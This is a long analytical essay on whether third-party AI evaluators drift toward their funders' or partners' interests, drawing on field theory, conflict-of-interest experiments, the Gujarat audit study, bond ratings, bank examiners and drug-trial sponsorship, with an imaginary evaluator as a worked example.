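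In *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, Neil Fligstein and Doug McAdam (2010) argue that most institutional theories assume too much agreement within fields and pay too little attention to who makes the rules. In their account, a field's members constantly manoeuvre for advantage. Incumbents have the most influence, and the rules tend to favour them. Challengers have little influence and can usually imagine a different arrangement, but they mostly go along with the existing one while they wait for an opportunity.

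Many fields also have governance units, bodies inside the field that keep it running smoothly and check whether members follow its rules. The 2010 paper gives trade associations, university accreditors and police internal affairs divisions as examples. *The Gist of It*, the first chapter of Fligstein and McAdam's book *A Theory of Fields* (2012), adds bond-rating agencies.

In the theory of strategic action fields, governance units generally protect incumbents, whatever reasons people gave for setting them up. They manage the field so that incumbents don't have to. They also publish standardised information that makes the existing rules seem natural, and build relationships with government officials whom incumbents can call on in a crisis. Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Into Strategic Action Fields*, compare these units to oil that reduces friction between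 moving parts.

Fligstein and McAdam support this strong claim with a few familiar examples instead of a count of how often governance units side with incumbents. They define governance units as internal to the field and distinct from state bodies with jurisdiction over it, so the claim does not directly apply to government institutes. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, is an obvious candidate for a governance unit. A third-party evaluator could become one if customers, insurers or the developers themselves came to treat its tests as the field's rules.

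If that happened, Fligstein and McAdam's theory and resource dependence would make different predictions. Resource dependence predicts that an evaluator that depends on access would be gentler with any company that controls access to its models, even a small start-up, than with developers of open-weight models. Fligstein and McAdam's theory predicts that an evaluator acting as a governance unit would be gentler with large, established companies, even those that publish their models. Reports on start-ups with private models and on large companies with open ones would be the most informative, because the theories disagree about which of these groups gets easier treatment.

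### AI safety as a field

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied AI safety in roughly these terms in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, an article in the internet research journal *First Monday*. They asked how the AI safety community develops and maintains itself, and analysed four settings where its members meet and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. By "epistemic culture" they mean the shared practices through which a group comes to count something as knowledge.

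Ahmed and her co-authors argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. These groups formed around effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival. To illustrate the process, they describe an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads the forums, chooses a career in AI for moral reasons and ends up building language models at a company, while reading safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. Recruitment and research reinforce each other, and members carry the community's ideas into companies, universities and policy organisations.

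On this account, the field already had close ties to AI companies through its members' careers, even without partnerships between organisations. That makes co-optation harder to identify, because an evaluator and a developer who hold similar views may have learned them in the same place years before they signed any agreement.

The FTX Future Fund made large grants in 2022 from the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange. Ahmed and her co-authors say many of these grants strengthened the community and extended its influence. After the exchange went bankrupt and the fund dissolved, they found the community "still going strong". This counts against the idea that a single donor held the community together, but it doesn't show that money was unimportant, because other donors with similar views remained.

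The study has limits as evidence about drift. By design, it describes one community in detail and mostly leaves out parallel ones, such as AI ethics researchers, so it can't show whether close networks and shared donors are peculiar to AI safety or common to any young research area. Its account of funding centres on 2022, before any government had set up an AI safety institute. It also describes how the community holds together without measuring whether particular organisations changed their priorities after taking particular funding.

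The replies have been fairly mild. When a reader posted the abstract and introduction on LessWrong, one of the community's forums, all three comments were about how hard the text was to read. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls the study an ethnography and accepts its warning about intellectual monoculture, but objects that it proposes no standards for research. *Epistemic Norms* recommends requiring researchers to publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders can challenge their claims. That could help, although researchers who work on unreleased models may need a company's permission to publish much.

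McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts, poses a more serious challenge. Many of the experts thought the main danger was that AI systems with the wrong goals would take over, but McLean found more opposition to this view than he expected, and more division than outsiders might suppose. A reader commenting on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, the forum version of his results, identified a group that wanted more independence from the leading companies. Seventeen interviews are too few to estimate how common any opinion is, but they are enough to suggest that "one coherent community" is too simple a description. This division is consistent with Fligstein and McAdam's view that members of a field can agree on what is at stake and still fight about nearly everything else.

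The evidence that AI safety is insular is stronger. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined 6,442 papers from 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that AI safety researchers who built their own institutions escaped some of academia's faults but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

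An insular community is not necessarily autonomous, since it can ignore university professors and still be very sensitive to its donors and to the companies that hire its members. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a critical account of the field, describes it as insular, with overlapping funding networks. Much of the critique concerns the field's intellectual ancestry, which it connects to eugenics, but the origins of ideas cannot show whether an organisation's priorities changed after it found a partner.

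The field's boundaries affect what counts as drift. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, consider a simple definition of AI safety as any research that aims to reduce harm from AI. They think many researchers would agree with this if asked, but work with a narrower definition in practice. Suppose an organisation moves from studying AI takeover to studying online fraud. It has left the field under the narrow definition, but has only changed topics under the broad one. An organisation's founding documents are therefore a better baseline for judging drift than any general definition of the field.

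The field has changed its topics. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a forum post that classifies events in the field's history, puts foundations and strategy at 67 per cent of events in 2005–2013 and 6 per cent by 2024–2026. Technical safety rose to about 60 per cent, and Anthropic became the most connected organisation. Anthropic's position could point to company influence, but the arrival of powerful models could also explain the shift, since researchers had none to experiment on in 2010. The percentages depend on which events the author counted, so they are better evidence of a large shift than of its exact size.

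Other recent work raises the question of autonomy but does not settle it. The editors of the First Monday issue that included the study by Ahmed and her co-authors claim that a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what computer scientists can publish (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*). Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, argue more broadly that those who fund and develop AI operate through networks of power and wealth that they try to preserve. *Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (2026) offers a method for identifying which values dominate the field. It suggests that an analyst might find that market values dominate, but offers this as an illustration, not a result.

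*The benefits of being between (many) fields* (Berman, Williams and Cohen, 2025) provides more direct evidence, based on 90 interviews about AI research, mostly in universities. It reports that recognition as an AI researcher can bring both money and prestige. This makes it hard to tell which one a researcher is pursuing.

Measuring the field's autonomy would require cases where peers' judgement and outside rewards conflict. One could ask researchers to rate evaluators' reports without knowing who wrote them, and then see which evaluators later received grants, model access and jobs at AI companies. If evaluators missed out on these rewards because their highly rated reports embarrassed a developer, and others then avoided the same topics, outside rewards would have outweighed peers' judgement. If evaluators kept producing such reports anyway, the field would be more autonomous than its critics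 believe.

### Telling the explanations apart

Testing field theories requires comparing the organisation with others that never had its partner. Lantern, the imaginary evaluator that signed an agreement with a large developer, tested other companies' models for dangerous capabilities in 80 per cent of its reports before the agreement and 50 per cent afterwards. Suppose four evaluators with no ties to any developer showed the same fall over the same period. Lantern's partner would then look like a poor explanation for this part of the change in Lantern's work. The evaluators may have copied one another, or they may all have learned that the tests had stopped being useful. If they all learned this, they should have changed at about the same time, and each should be able to name the evidence that persuaded it.

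The order of events also matters because, if Lantern changed first and the other four copied it, the developer could have influenced all five through one agreement. Evaluators without the tie would then have changed as much as Lantern, and a simple comparison would wrongly suggest that the developer had no influence. Co-optation of a prominent organisation and imitation by the rest can both contribute to the same drift.

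Coercive isomorphism overlaps with co-optation and resource dependence, because the pressure may come from an organisation that others depend on. The isomorphism row below therefore covers only imitation and professional norms.

| Explanation | What should happen | Where it should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | Priorities move towards those of a particular partner | In organisations with a tie to that partner, after the tie forms or while they seek it | Organisations without the tie change just as much, and did not copy those with it |
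| Isomorphism | Organisations adopt similar priorities and practices | Also in organisations without the tie, after they copy an admired one or hire from the same places | Organisations without the tie stay as they were |
| Decoupling | Published texts and actual conduct part | Where outsiders can read the policy but cannot easily check the work | Staff follow the policy even when this delays a product or loses a contract |
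| Field autonomy | Work moves towards whatever outsiders reward | Where money or political power outweighs peers' judgement, with or without a partner | Organisations keep doing work that peers respect and outsiders punish |
| Governance units | Those who apply the rules favour incumbents | Where an incumbent and a challenger have the same fault | Both get the same treatment |

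## Experiments on evaluators chosen or paid by those they judge

Lantern's reports might have changed because of its partner, its rivals or new evidence, and an outsider who sees only the reports has to infer which. Researchers can reduce this guesswork with experiments, in which they randomly assign who works for whom, or under which rules, and compare the results. They have run such experiments with accountants, students and environmental auditors.

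These experiments measure bias in judgements and reports, not mission drift. An evaluator can keep its purpose and topics while its findings become slightly too favourable, or abandon its purpose and still report accurately on what it now studies. Bias could lead to drift, though, because leaders who believe overly favourable findings may reasonably decide that an old concern no longer deserves funding.

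### Taking a side without noticing

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that professionals are often unaware of how far a conflict of interest has compromised them, which they call moral seduction. Many rules on conflicts of interest assume that people know when they are shading the truth and could stop if they chose. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, looked for unconscious bias of the kind the 2006 paper describes in three experiments.

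The first experiment involved 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each read five cases in which a company had made an accounting choice that the rules did not clearly settle, such as counting lifetime membership fees as income in the year it received them. The researchers told half the auditors that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the other half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

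The difference is modest, and because the cases had no correct answer, it can't show which group was closer to the truth. But these auditors had unusual reasons to be careful. Their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after being convicted of obstructing justice. The cases were also hypothetical, so nobody stood to win or lose a client.

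In the second experiment, the researchers put 112 paid volunteers into groups of four, each made up of a buyer and a seller of a company and an agent for each of them. The agents first advised their clients openly. Then each agent gave the experimenter a private valuation, after being told to be as impartial as possible. The benchmark was $14 million, the value that eight professors of accounting and finance had put on the company, and an agent who came within $3 million of it earned an extra $3. The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million, although they had all read the same information.

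The agents knew their role had affected them but greatly underestimated how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their valuations by an average of $130,000, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors' figure.

The agents' private valuations did not differ significantly with how they were paid, though Moore and his co-authors had expected financial incentives to make the bias worse. Some agents got a flat $9, others were paid partly according to the sale price, and the rest got a small fee plus whatever future business the client chose to give them, worth up to $10. In the third experiment, with another 112 people, every agent got a flat $9 and the researchers varied how well the agents knew their clients. Some never met them, some sat beside them and exchanged paperwork, and some first talked with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. Sellers'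 agents again gave higher private valuations than buyers' agents, $16.5 million against $11.3 million, and closeness made no significant difference.

The experiments are too small to rule out an effect of pay or friendship. Each had 56 agents spread over six conditions, or about nine people in each, so only a very large effect would have been clear. In the third experiment, agents who never met their clients erred in the client's favour by $1.4 million on average, and the others by $3.5 million. That gap could be real or due to chance. There is stronger evidence that taking a side was enough to bias people, even though they had nothing to gain from the bias and could earn a small reward for avoiding it.

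Moore and colleagues also consider that agents may simply have wanted their private valuations to match their public advice. They reply that working professionals would feel this pressure even more strongly. A more serious limitation, in their view, is that nobody in the experiments could be punished for fraud, as a real auditor can.

The volunteers had the job of helping a client, which a third-party evaluator usually doesn't have, so the results apply most directly to an organisation that both helps developers and evaluates them. If Lantern's staff helped a developer design its safeguards and later judged those safeguards, their report would probably be more favourable than an outsider's, even if they were honest and the developer had paid them nothing. Giving the two jobs to different organisations would probably help more than telling the staff to be objective.

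### Disclosing the conflict

The usual response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, find that virtually every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure. METR, for example, has disclosed how free access might influence it. Disclosure takes little effort, and it seems only fair to let readers decide how much to believe.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, used jars of coins to test whether disclosing a conflict of interest is an effective remedy. Some students estimated a jar's value after a brief look from a distance, with advice from others who could examine it closely. A trade-press report on the research, *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, describes 146 students and six jars worth between $10.01 and $27.06. The estimators earned more for being accurate. Some advisers also earned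 more when the estimator was accurate, while others earned more when the estimate was high. The researchers disclosed this second arrangement to some estimators but not to others.

Disclosing a conflict of interest made the advice worse, because advisers exaggerated more when they knew that the estimator would learn of the conflict. Estimators generally discounted conflicted advice too little, even when they knew about the conflict. Disclosure can therefore make estimators more sceptical but less accurate. In an invented example, a jar holds $15. If the conflict is hidden, the adviser says $19, and the estimator takes off $1 and guesses $18, which is $3 too high. If the conflict is disclosed, the adviser says $24, and the estimator takes off $4 and guesses $20, which is $5 too high.

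A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), studied two reasons why advisers might exaggerate more after disclosing a conflict of interest. One is strategic, since advisers who expect listeners to discount their figure can inflate it first. The other, called moral licensing, is that advisers feel freer to mislead people who have been warned.

In his doctoral dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain offers several explanations for why listeners correct too little. To correct accurately, they would have to know how strongly the conflict had affected this particular adviser, which is hard even for an expert. People also find it difficult to ignore a number once they have heard it. In one study he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number, treated the sum as a year, and then guessed when Attila the Hun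 was defeated in Europe. Their guesses leaned towards that year, although it was obviously irrelevant. Finally, few patients can imagine that conflicts of interest affect their own doctor, even though many accept that they affect doctors in general.

A student who advises a stranger about a jar has little reputation to lose, and disclosure did better in some other experiments. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and norms reduced the harm in some of these. But they argue that the favourable results often apply poorly to real life, because the experiments make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain helped start this line of research, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but the objection is a good one because readers of an AI evaluation will rarely face an evaluator who is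 obviously lying.

Deck and Tracy ran a later coin-jar experiment, reported in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, in which advisers had reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can still make outcomes worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring in AI evaluation, because the developer often picks the evaluator while the public relies on the report. Evaluators might compete for developers' business by being lenient.

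Still, evaluators usually publish something about their methods, and other researchers can criticise it. Disclosing a conflict of interest may be most useful for prompting those researchers to look harder. An ordinary reader can do little with the knowledge that an evaluator might have had a reason to be lenient. In the trade-press report, Moore goes further and says people should try to eliminate conflicts, not just disclose them.

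### Who hires the auditor

One way to eliminate the conflict is to let someone other than the party being judged hire the evaluator. A company's managers often have a large say in who audits its accounts, even though investors rely on the audit. Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, built a laboratory market to test what would happen if investors hired and fired the auditors instead. The laboratory also let them measure violations of independence directly, which is very difficult in an ordinary audit because outsiders see the auditor's report but not the auditor's private beliefs.

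Auditors violated their independence less often when investors could hire and fire them. This supports resource dependence theory, since the auditors' conduct changed with who could end their contracts. It also shows that independence depends on more than character or professional training.

Investors make good employers for an auditor because a false report can cost them money. It is less clear who could fill this role in AI. Insurers might, if they had to pay for the damage a model did. A government might too, but if it also wanted its own country's companies to beat foreign rivals, it would have mixed feelings about a damaging report. Experimental markets also leave out much of what affects whether real auditors are honest, including careers, friendships and the threat of a lawsuit.

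### Environmental audits in Gujarat

Evidence from working auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where the more polluting factories have had to submit an environmental audit every year since 1996. Each factory chooses and pays its audit firm. The auditors measure air and water pollution on three visits and send their report to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, point out that the system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its right to do audits.

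The regulators, the auditors and the factories agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories and auditors said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. The average price was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. At these prices, auditors probably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and her co-authors worked with the regulator to change the rules for 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473 in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 continued as before. The experiment covered the audits for 2009 and 2010.

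Under the new rules, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, so that factories could not choose their own. They paid auditors from a central pool at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees per audit. This covered the cost of proper measurements and left a small profit. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

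Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these factories were within the legal limit for particles in smoke, and that 73 per cent were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent over the limit.

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules reported compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks showed. The new rules reduced this excess by 23 points, or about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules in the same year also reported compliance less often at the factories under the new rules, so the improvement did not come only from better firms joining the scheme.

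About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The drop was mainly in water pollution and at the dirtiest factories, while the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and her co-authors explain this pattern by noting that the regulator acted mainly against extreme violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent where a factory was only slightly over.

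The size of the fall in pollution is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few very dirty factories under the old rules account for part of the estimated fall, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine, because the same factories had bad records and high readings for other pollutants.

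### What the Gujarat experiment cannot separate

Every factory under the new rules got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment, higher pay, re-checks or bonuses. Bonuses have the best separate evidence because they started a year later than the rest. Reported pollution at these factories jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonuses began. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence for re-checks, because auditors who had recently been re-checked at a factory under the old rules reported more accurately at factories under those rules.

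Duflo and her co-authors think that most parts of the package would have done little alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. Without re-checks, auditors could keep any extra pay or hand some of it back to the factory. With random assignment alone, the old price would not have covered the cost of the measurements. This is economic reasoning, not an experimental result, but it should worry anyone who wants to copy only one part. A pooled fund for AI evaluators, for example, might pay them centrally but still let each developer choose its own evaluator.

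The experiment was also short, and its authors point out that the people doing the re-checks might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

### How much carries over to AI evaluation

The Gujarat results suggest that when an evaluator's income depends on pleasing the organisation it judges, formal rules may not keep it honest. They don't show how biased AI evaluators are. Gujarat's auditors often worked for less than the cost of an honest audit, whereas METR takes no money from AI companies. METR depends on the companies mainly for access, which they would still control if evaluators were paid centrally.

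Random assignment of auditors was possible in Gujarat because a factory that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity, but only about 70 per cent of factories filed a report in a typical year. An AI developer that disliked its assigned evaluator could refuse access unless a law or contract prevented it from doing so. Developers might agree to let an outside body choose their evaluators, but without a law they could leave the agreement after a bad report.

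There are also far fewer organisations to assign. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, but there might be only two or three evaluators qualified to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons. Duflo and her co-authors suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books, and an evaluator would also need time to understand a developer's internal systems. However, longer assignments give personal loyalties more time to develop. The null result on closeness in the experiments by Moore and colleagues is weak evidence against this risk, because their volunteers had known each other for only a few minutes.

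The factories cleaned up because they expected the regulator to punish the worst offenders. If nobody can delay an AI model's release or penalise its developer, a more truthful report might only change what the public knows.

The re-check is the hardest part to copy in AI evaluation. Pollution has a true value, so two teams using the same equipment at the same pipe should get similar readings. Duflo and her co-authors estimated that travel, sampling and laboratory work for an audit cost about 26,000 rupees, or roughly $500. Because AI risk has no agreed measure, two careful evaluators can disagree about whether a model is dangerous if they choose different tests, have different amounts of time, or differ about how far laboratory results apply to the real world. A bonus for accuracy would require an answer that both evaluators accepted.

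Narrower claims are easier to check. If the developer keeps the same version of a model available, a second evaluator can repeat a test and compare the scores. Suppose the first evaluator publishes 50 test results, ten of which make the model look safer than it is, and the second repeats ten of the 50, picked at random. The chance that none of the misleading results is picked is about 8 per cent. As in Gujarat, a fairly small number of re-checks could discourage false reporting, provided the first evaluator can't predict which results will be re-checked.

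But re-checks of this kind cover only the tests an evaluator has published. Lantern had stopped publishing dangerous-capability tests on its partner's models, and a second evaluator could have repeated every test in its reports on office work without finding anything wrong.

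## Statistical studies of funding, independence and priorities

Few organisations would let a researcher choose their funders at random, so most evidence about working organisations comes from records they produced for other reasons, such as bond ratings, bank examinations and published papers. Fair comparisons are hard to find because an evaluator that accepts a company's money may already have differed from one that refuses it. Researchers who overlook that earlier difference would count it as an effect of the money.

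### Bond ratings

A credit rating agency judges how likely a company is to repay its bonds. Standard and Poor's (S&P) charged the investors who read its ratings until July 1974, when it began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses the gap between the two dates to compare the agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

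When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P charged them too, S&P's ratings rose and the difference disappeared. A stronger economy should have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't easily explain why S&P caught up.

The average rise was about 20 per cent of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate on a bond by about a tenth of a percentage point and saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. Ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring S&P higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. That pattern is hard to explain if S&P had become more generous to all issuers.

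*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that rating agencies became more accurate and timely at predicting default after they began charging issuers, compared with agencies that investors still paid. The higher ratings may therefore have been more accurate, perhaps because companies told the agencies more once they were customers. But an agency could both learn more from its clients and inflate their ratings.

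Researchers can use evidence to debate whether bond ratings were accurate or lenient, because they can eventually see which bonds defaulted. If an AI evaluator reports that a model is very unlikely to cause a catastrophe, years without one would not show whether the report was accurate or lenient.

### Bank examiners who take turns

American banks can operate under a state or a national charter, which gives them some choice over who examines them. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, switched federal regulators in 2007 after its existing ones became more critical of its business. A simple comparison of banks under strict and lenient regulators would therefore mix up differences between the regulators with differences between the banks.

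In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners took turns inspecting, every 12 or 18 months. Both applied the same rules and rated the bank from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). Because the calendar decided whose turn it was, federal examiners had no reason to arrive more often when a bank was getting into trouble.

Between 1996 and 2010, federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades to bank ratings and state examiners made 38 per cent. State examiners also made 55 per cent of the upgrades, which undid some of the federal decisions. The difference was largest in the ratings for management, where examiners probably have the most discretion. Banks also held more capital and reported more bad loans under federal examiners.

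States with more lenient examiners had higher rates of bank failure, and more of their banks failed to repay the government's rescue money after the 2008 crisis. Banks on which the two sets of examiners disagreed more were also more likely to get into severe trouble later. State examiners might have been lenient because they knew local banks better, but that would not explain why leniency went with worse results.

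Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high and when their agencies were short of money and skilled staff. Bans on accepting company money and job offers would have done little about either cause.

This matters for AI because Anthropic has compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners, and because governments now run AI institutes of their own. An institute could go easy on a domestic developer because its minister worries about jobs or foreign competition, even if the developer never offers anyone anything. Sharing the work between evaluators can also weaken supervision. Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was stricter before the rotation began, when banks faced federal and state examiners in the same year. The rotation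 included only banks with a rating of 1 or 2, however, so the study is weaker evidence of how examiners treat banks already in serious trouble.

### Factory audits and drug trials

Companies that buy from factories around the world often rely on auditors to check that suppliers follow a code of conduct. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied what affects the number of violations these auditors report. A later summary (Hugill, Short and Toffel, 2021) describes nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer, when the team had visited that supplier before, and when the team was less experienced or less trained.

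The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment. The result on repeat visits is better evidence about familiarity than the laboratory experiments could give. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), an earlier account of the same research, cites these results in support of rotating auditors and barring organisations from paying their own.

Both results are less secure than the one on bank examiners. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better factories, or may want a certificate to show new customers. A factory may also have fixed the problems found in its first audit, so a returning team should be compared with a new team making a second visit.

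Medicine has enough studies for researchers to pool them. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded by other sources. The sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked. If 50 out of 100 independently funded studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would.

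The usual checks for poor methods did not explain the difference. Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017) lists several other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including how the question is framed, how the study is designed and which results are reported. For example, a company could test its new drug against too small a dose of an old one. Even if the researchers measured everything honestly, the new drug would look better than it was. An AI evaluator could similarly distort a result by giving a model too little time or too few tools to show what it can do.

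Companies may also sponsor trials mainly of drugs they already expect to work, which would produce more favourable results without any bias. But Lundh and colleagues found, from six of the papers, that the conclusions of sponsored studies were 17 per cent less likely to agree with the studies' own results. The choice of drugs can't explain this, because a drug's effectiveness is no reason for a study's conclusions to differ from its data. Readers of AI evaluations should probably take particular care to check the summary against the results.

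### Lenders and charities

A rating agency could inflate its clients' ratings for decades without changing its basic purpose, so researchers have to study whole organisations to find out whether dependence changes that purpose. The results of those studies are mixed.

Researchers usually measure drift among microfinance lenders by average loan size, which Armendáriz and Szafarz treat as a stand-in for customers' poverty in the *Handbook of Microfinance*. In *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) used 11 years of data on lenders in many countries and found that the average loan had not grown across the industry, and that lenders had not moved towards city customers or lending to individuals.

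Loans did tend to be larger where average profits or average costs were higher. The result for costs is more surprising, because it suggests that a lender could drift without greedy investors. If each loan becomes more expensive to administer, the lender may need to make bigger loans to cover its expenses. Mersland and Strøm recommend that lenders pay more attention to efficiency.

*Mission Drift in Microfinance* (2009), however, used 2007 data on 600 lenders in 84 countries and found signs of drift among those that were commercialising rapidly, whose average loans grew as their mix of customers changed. Both studies could be right, because an industry average can hide drift in a minority of lenders. Suppose ten lenders each start with an average loan of $100. If two raise theirs to $150 and the other eight cut theirs to $87.50, the industry average is still $100.

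Critics of President George W. Bush's plans to fund religious charities argued that the money would make the charities reluctant to criticise the government. *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) examined religious organisations, social service agencies and other non-profits whose main purpose was not advocacy. Stanford Social Innovation Review (2004) reported that the results seemed to cast doubt on the critics' argument. Later researchers have cited the study as evidence that government money can encourage political activity.

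That finding doesn't hold among non-governmental organisations on the European Union's lobbying register, where those that get a larger share of their budget from governments spend less on lobbying. The amount of political activity is also an imperfect measure of independence. A charity that runs shelters on a government contract might lobby hard for a bigger shelter budget but never criticise the housing policy that leaves people homeless.

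Even so, these results are a problem for the simplest account of co-optation, in which dependence on a powerful partner is enough to make an organisation serve that partner. If that were true, most charities that live on public money should have cut back their advocacy, and researchers should have found the decline easily. Defenders of the account can reply that the effects cancelled out, perhaps because some charities became timid while others used the money to hire people who could lobby. But then dependence affects organisations differently, and defenders need to explain which organisations will respond in which way.

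A partner may influence an organisation only on decisions the partner cares about. S&P's ratings rose only where S&P or the issuer had more to gain. The TVA gave way on farming, which the colleges cared about, but not on electricity. A government that pays a church to run a food bank may not mind what the church says about other matters. On this view, an AI evaluator's dependence on a developer should first affect what the evaluator writes about that developer's unreleased models. Its budget and its public position on regulation might not change for years, and a study that averaged all its work could find no effect.

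Outside funding therefore need not cause drift. Anyone who accuses a particular organisation of drifting can't use its list of funders as proof.

### How partners choose each other

Companies and governments rarely choose partners at random. They tend to pick organisations that already resemble them, and organisations approach funders they expect to agree with. If researchers compare organisations that have partners with organisations that don't, the result is a sum of two things:

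observed difference = effect of the partnership + difference that would have existed anyway

The last term is the selection problem, and it can be large. Suppose there are 20 evaluators, and partnerships have no effect on any of them. Ten devote 80 per cent of their reports to dangerous capabilities, and the other ten devote 20 per cent. A developer that would rather avoid that topic signs agreements with eight of the second group and two of the first. Its ten partners average 32 per cent, and the rest average 68 per cent. A researcher who saw only these averages might conclude that the partnerships had lowered the share by 36 percentage points, even though they had no effect.

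Selection can also hide real drift. A developer that wanted credibility might choose a strict evaluator that devoted 80 per cent of its reports to dangerous capabilities. If that share later fell to 50 per cent, and evaluators without partners had always been at 50 per cent, the comparison would show no difference.

Comparing each organisation with its own past, as in the Lantern example, removes the effect of lasting differences between organisations, but not of changes already under way. For example, a director who has lost interest in dangerous capabilities may be especially likely to seek an agreement with a developer. The evaluator's work on those capabilities would then keep falling after the agreement, as it would have without one. Researchers can look for such a decline in the years before the agreement, if the organisation existed then.

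A better remedy is to find cases where something unrelated to an organisation's work determined whether it got a partner, as the calendar did for the banks. A foundation with 20 suitable applicants and money for ten could draw lots, and researchers could compare the two groups a few years later. Developers could also draw lots for early access when more evaluators want it than they can accommodate.

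A funder can also change a field by choosing which projects to support, without changing any researcher's mind. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the tobacco industry's Council for Tobacco Research did this. By 1986 the council claimed more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 scientific papers. The people who chose the projects were often lawyers, and they rejected proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Much of this research was sound, and the scientists may never have changed their opinions. But those whose questions suited the industry could hire students and buy equipment, while others had to look for funding elsewhere. The motive became public only when lawsuits forced the release of the documents.

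### What AI researchers publish

Abdalla and Abdalla searched the websites of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for grants and awards. Of the professors whose funding they could establish, 52 per cent had at some time received money directly from a large technology company. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 out of 33 (58 per cent) had received such money.

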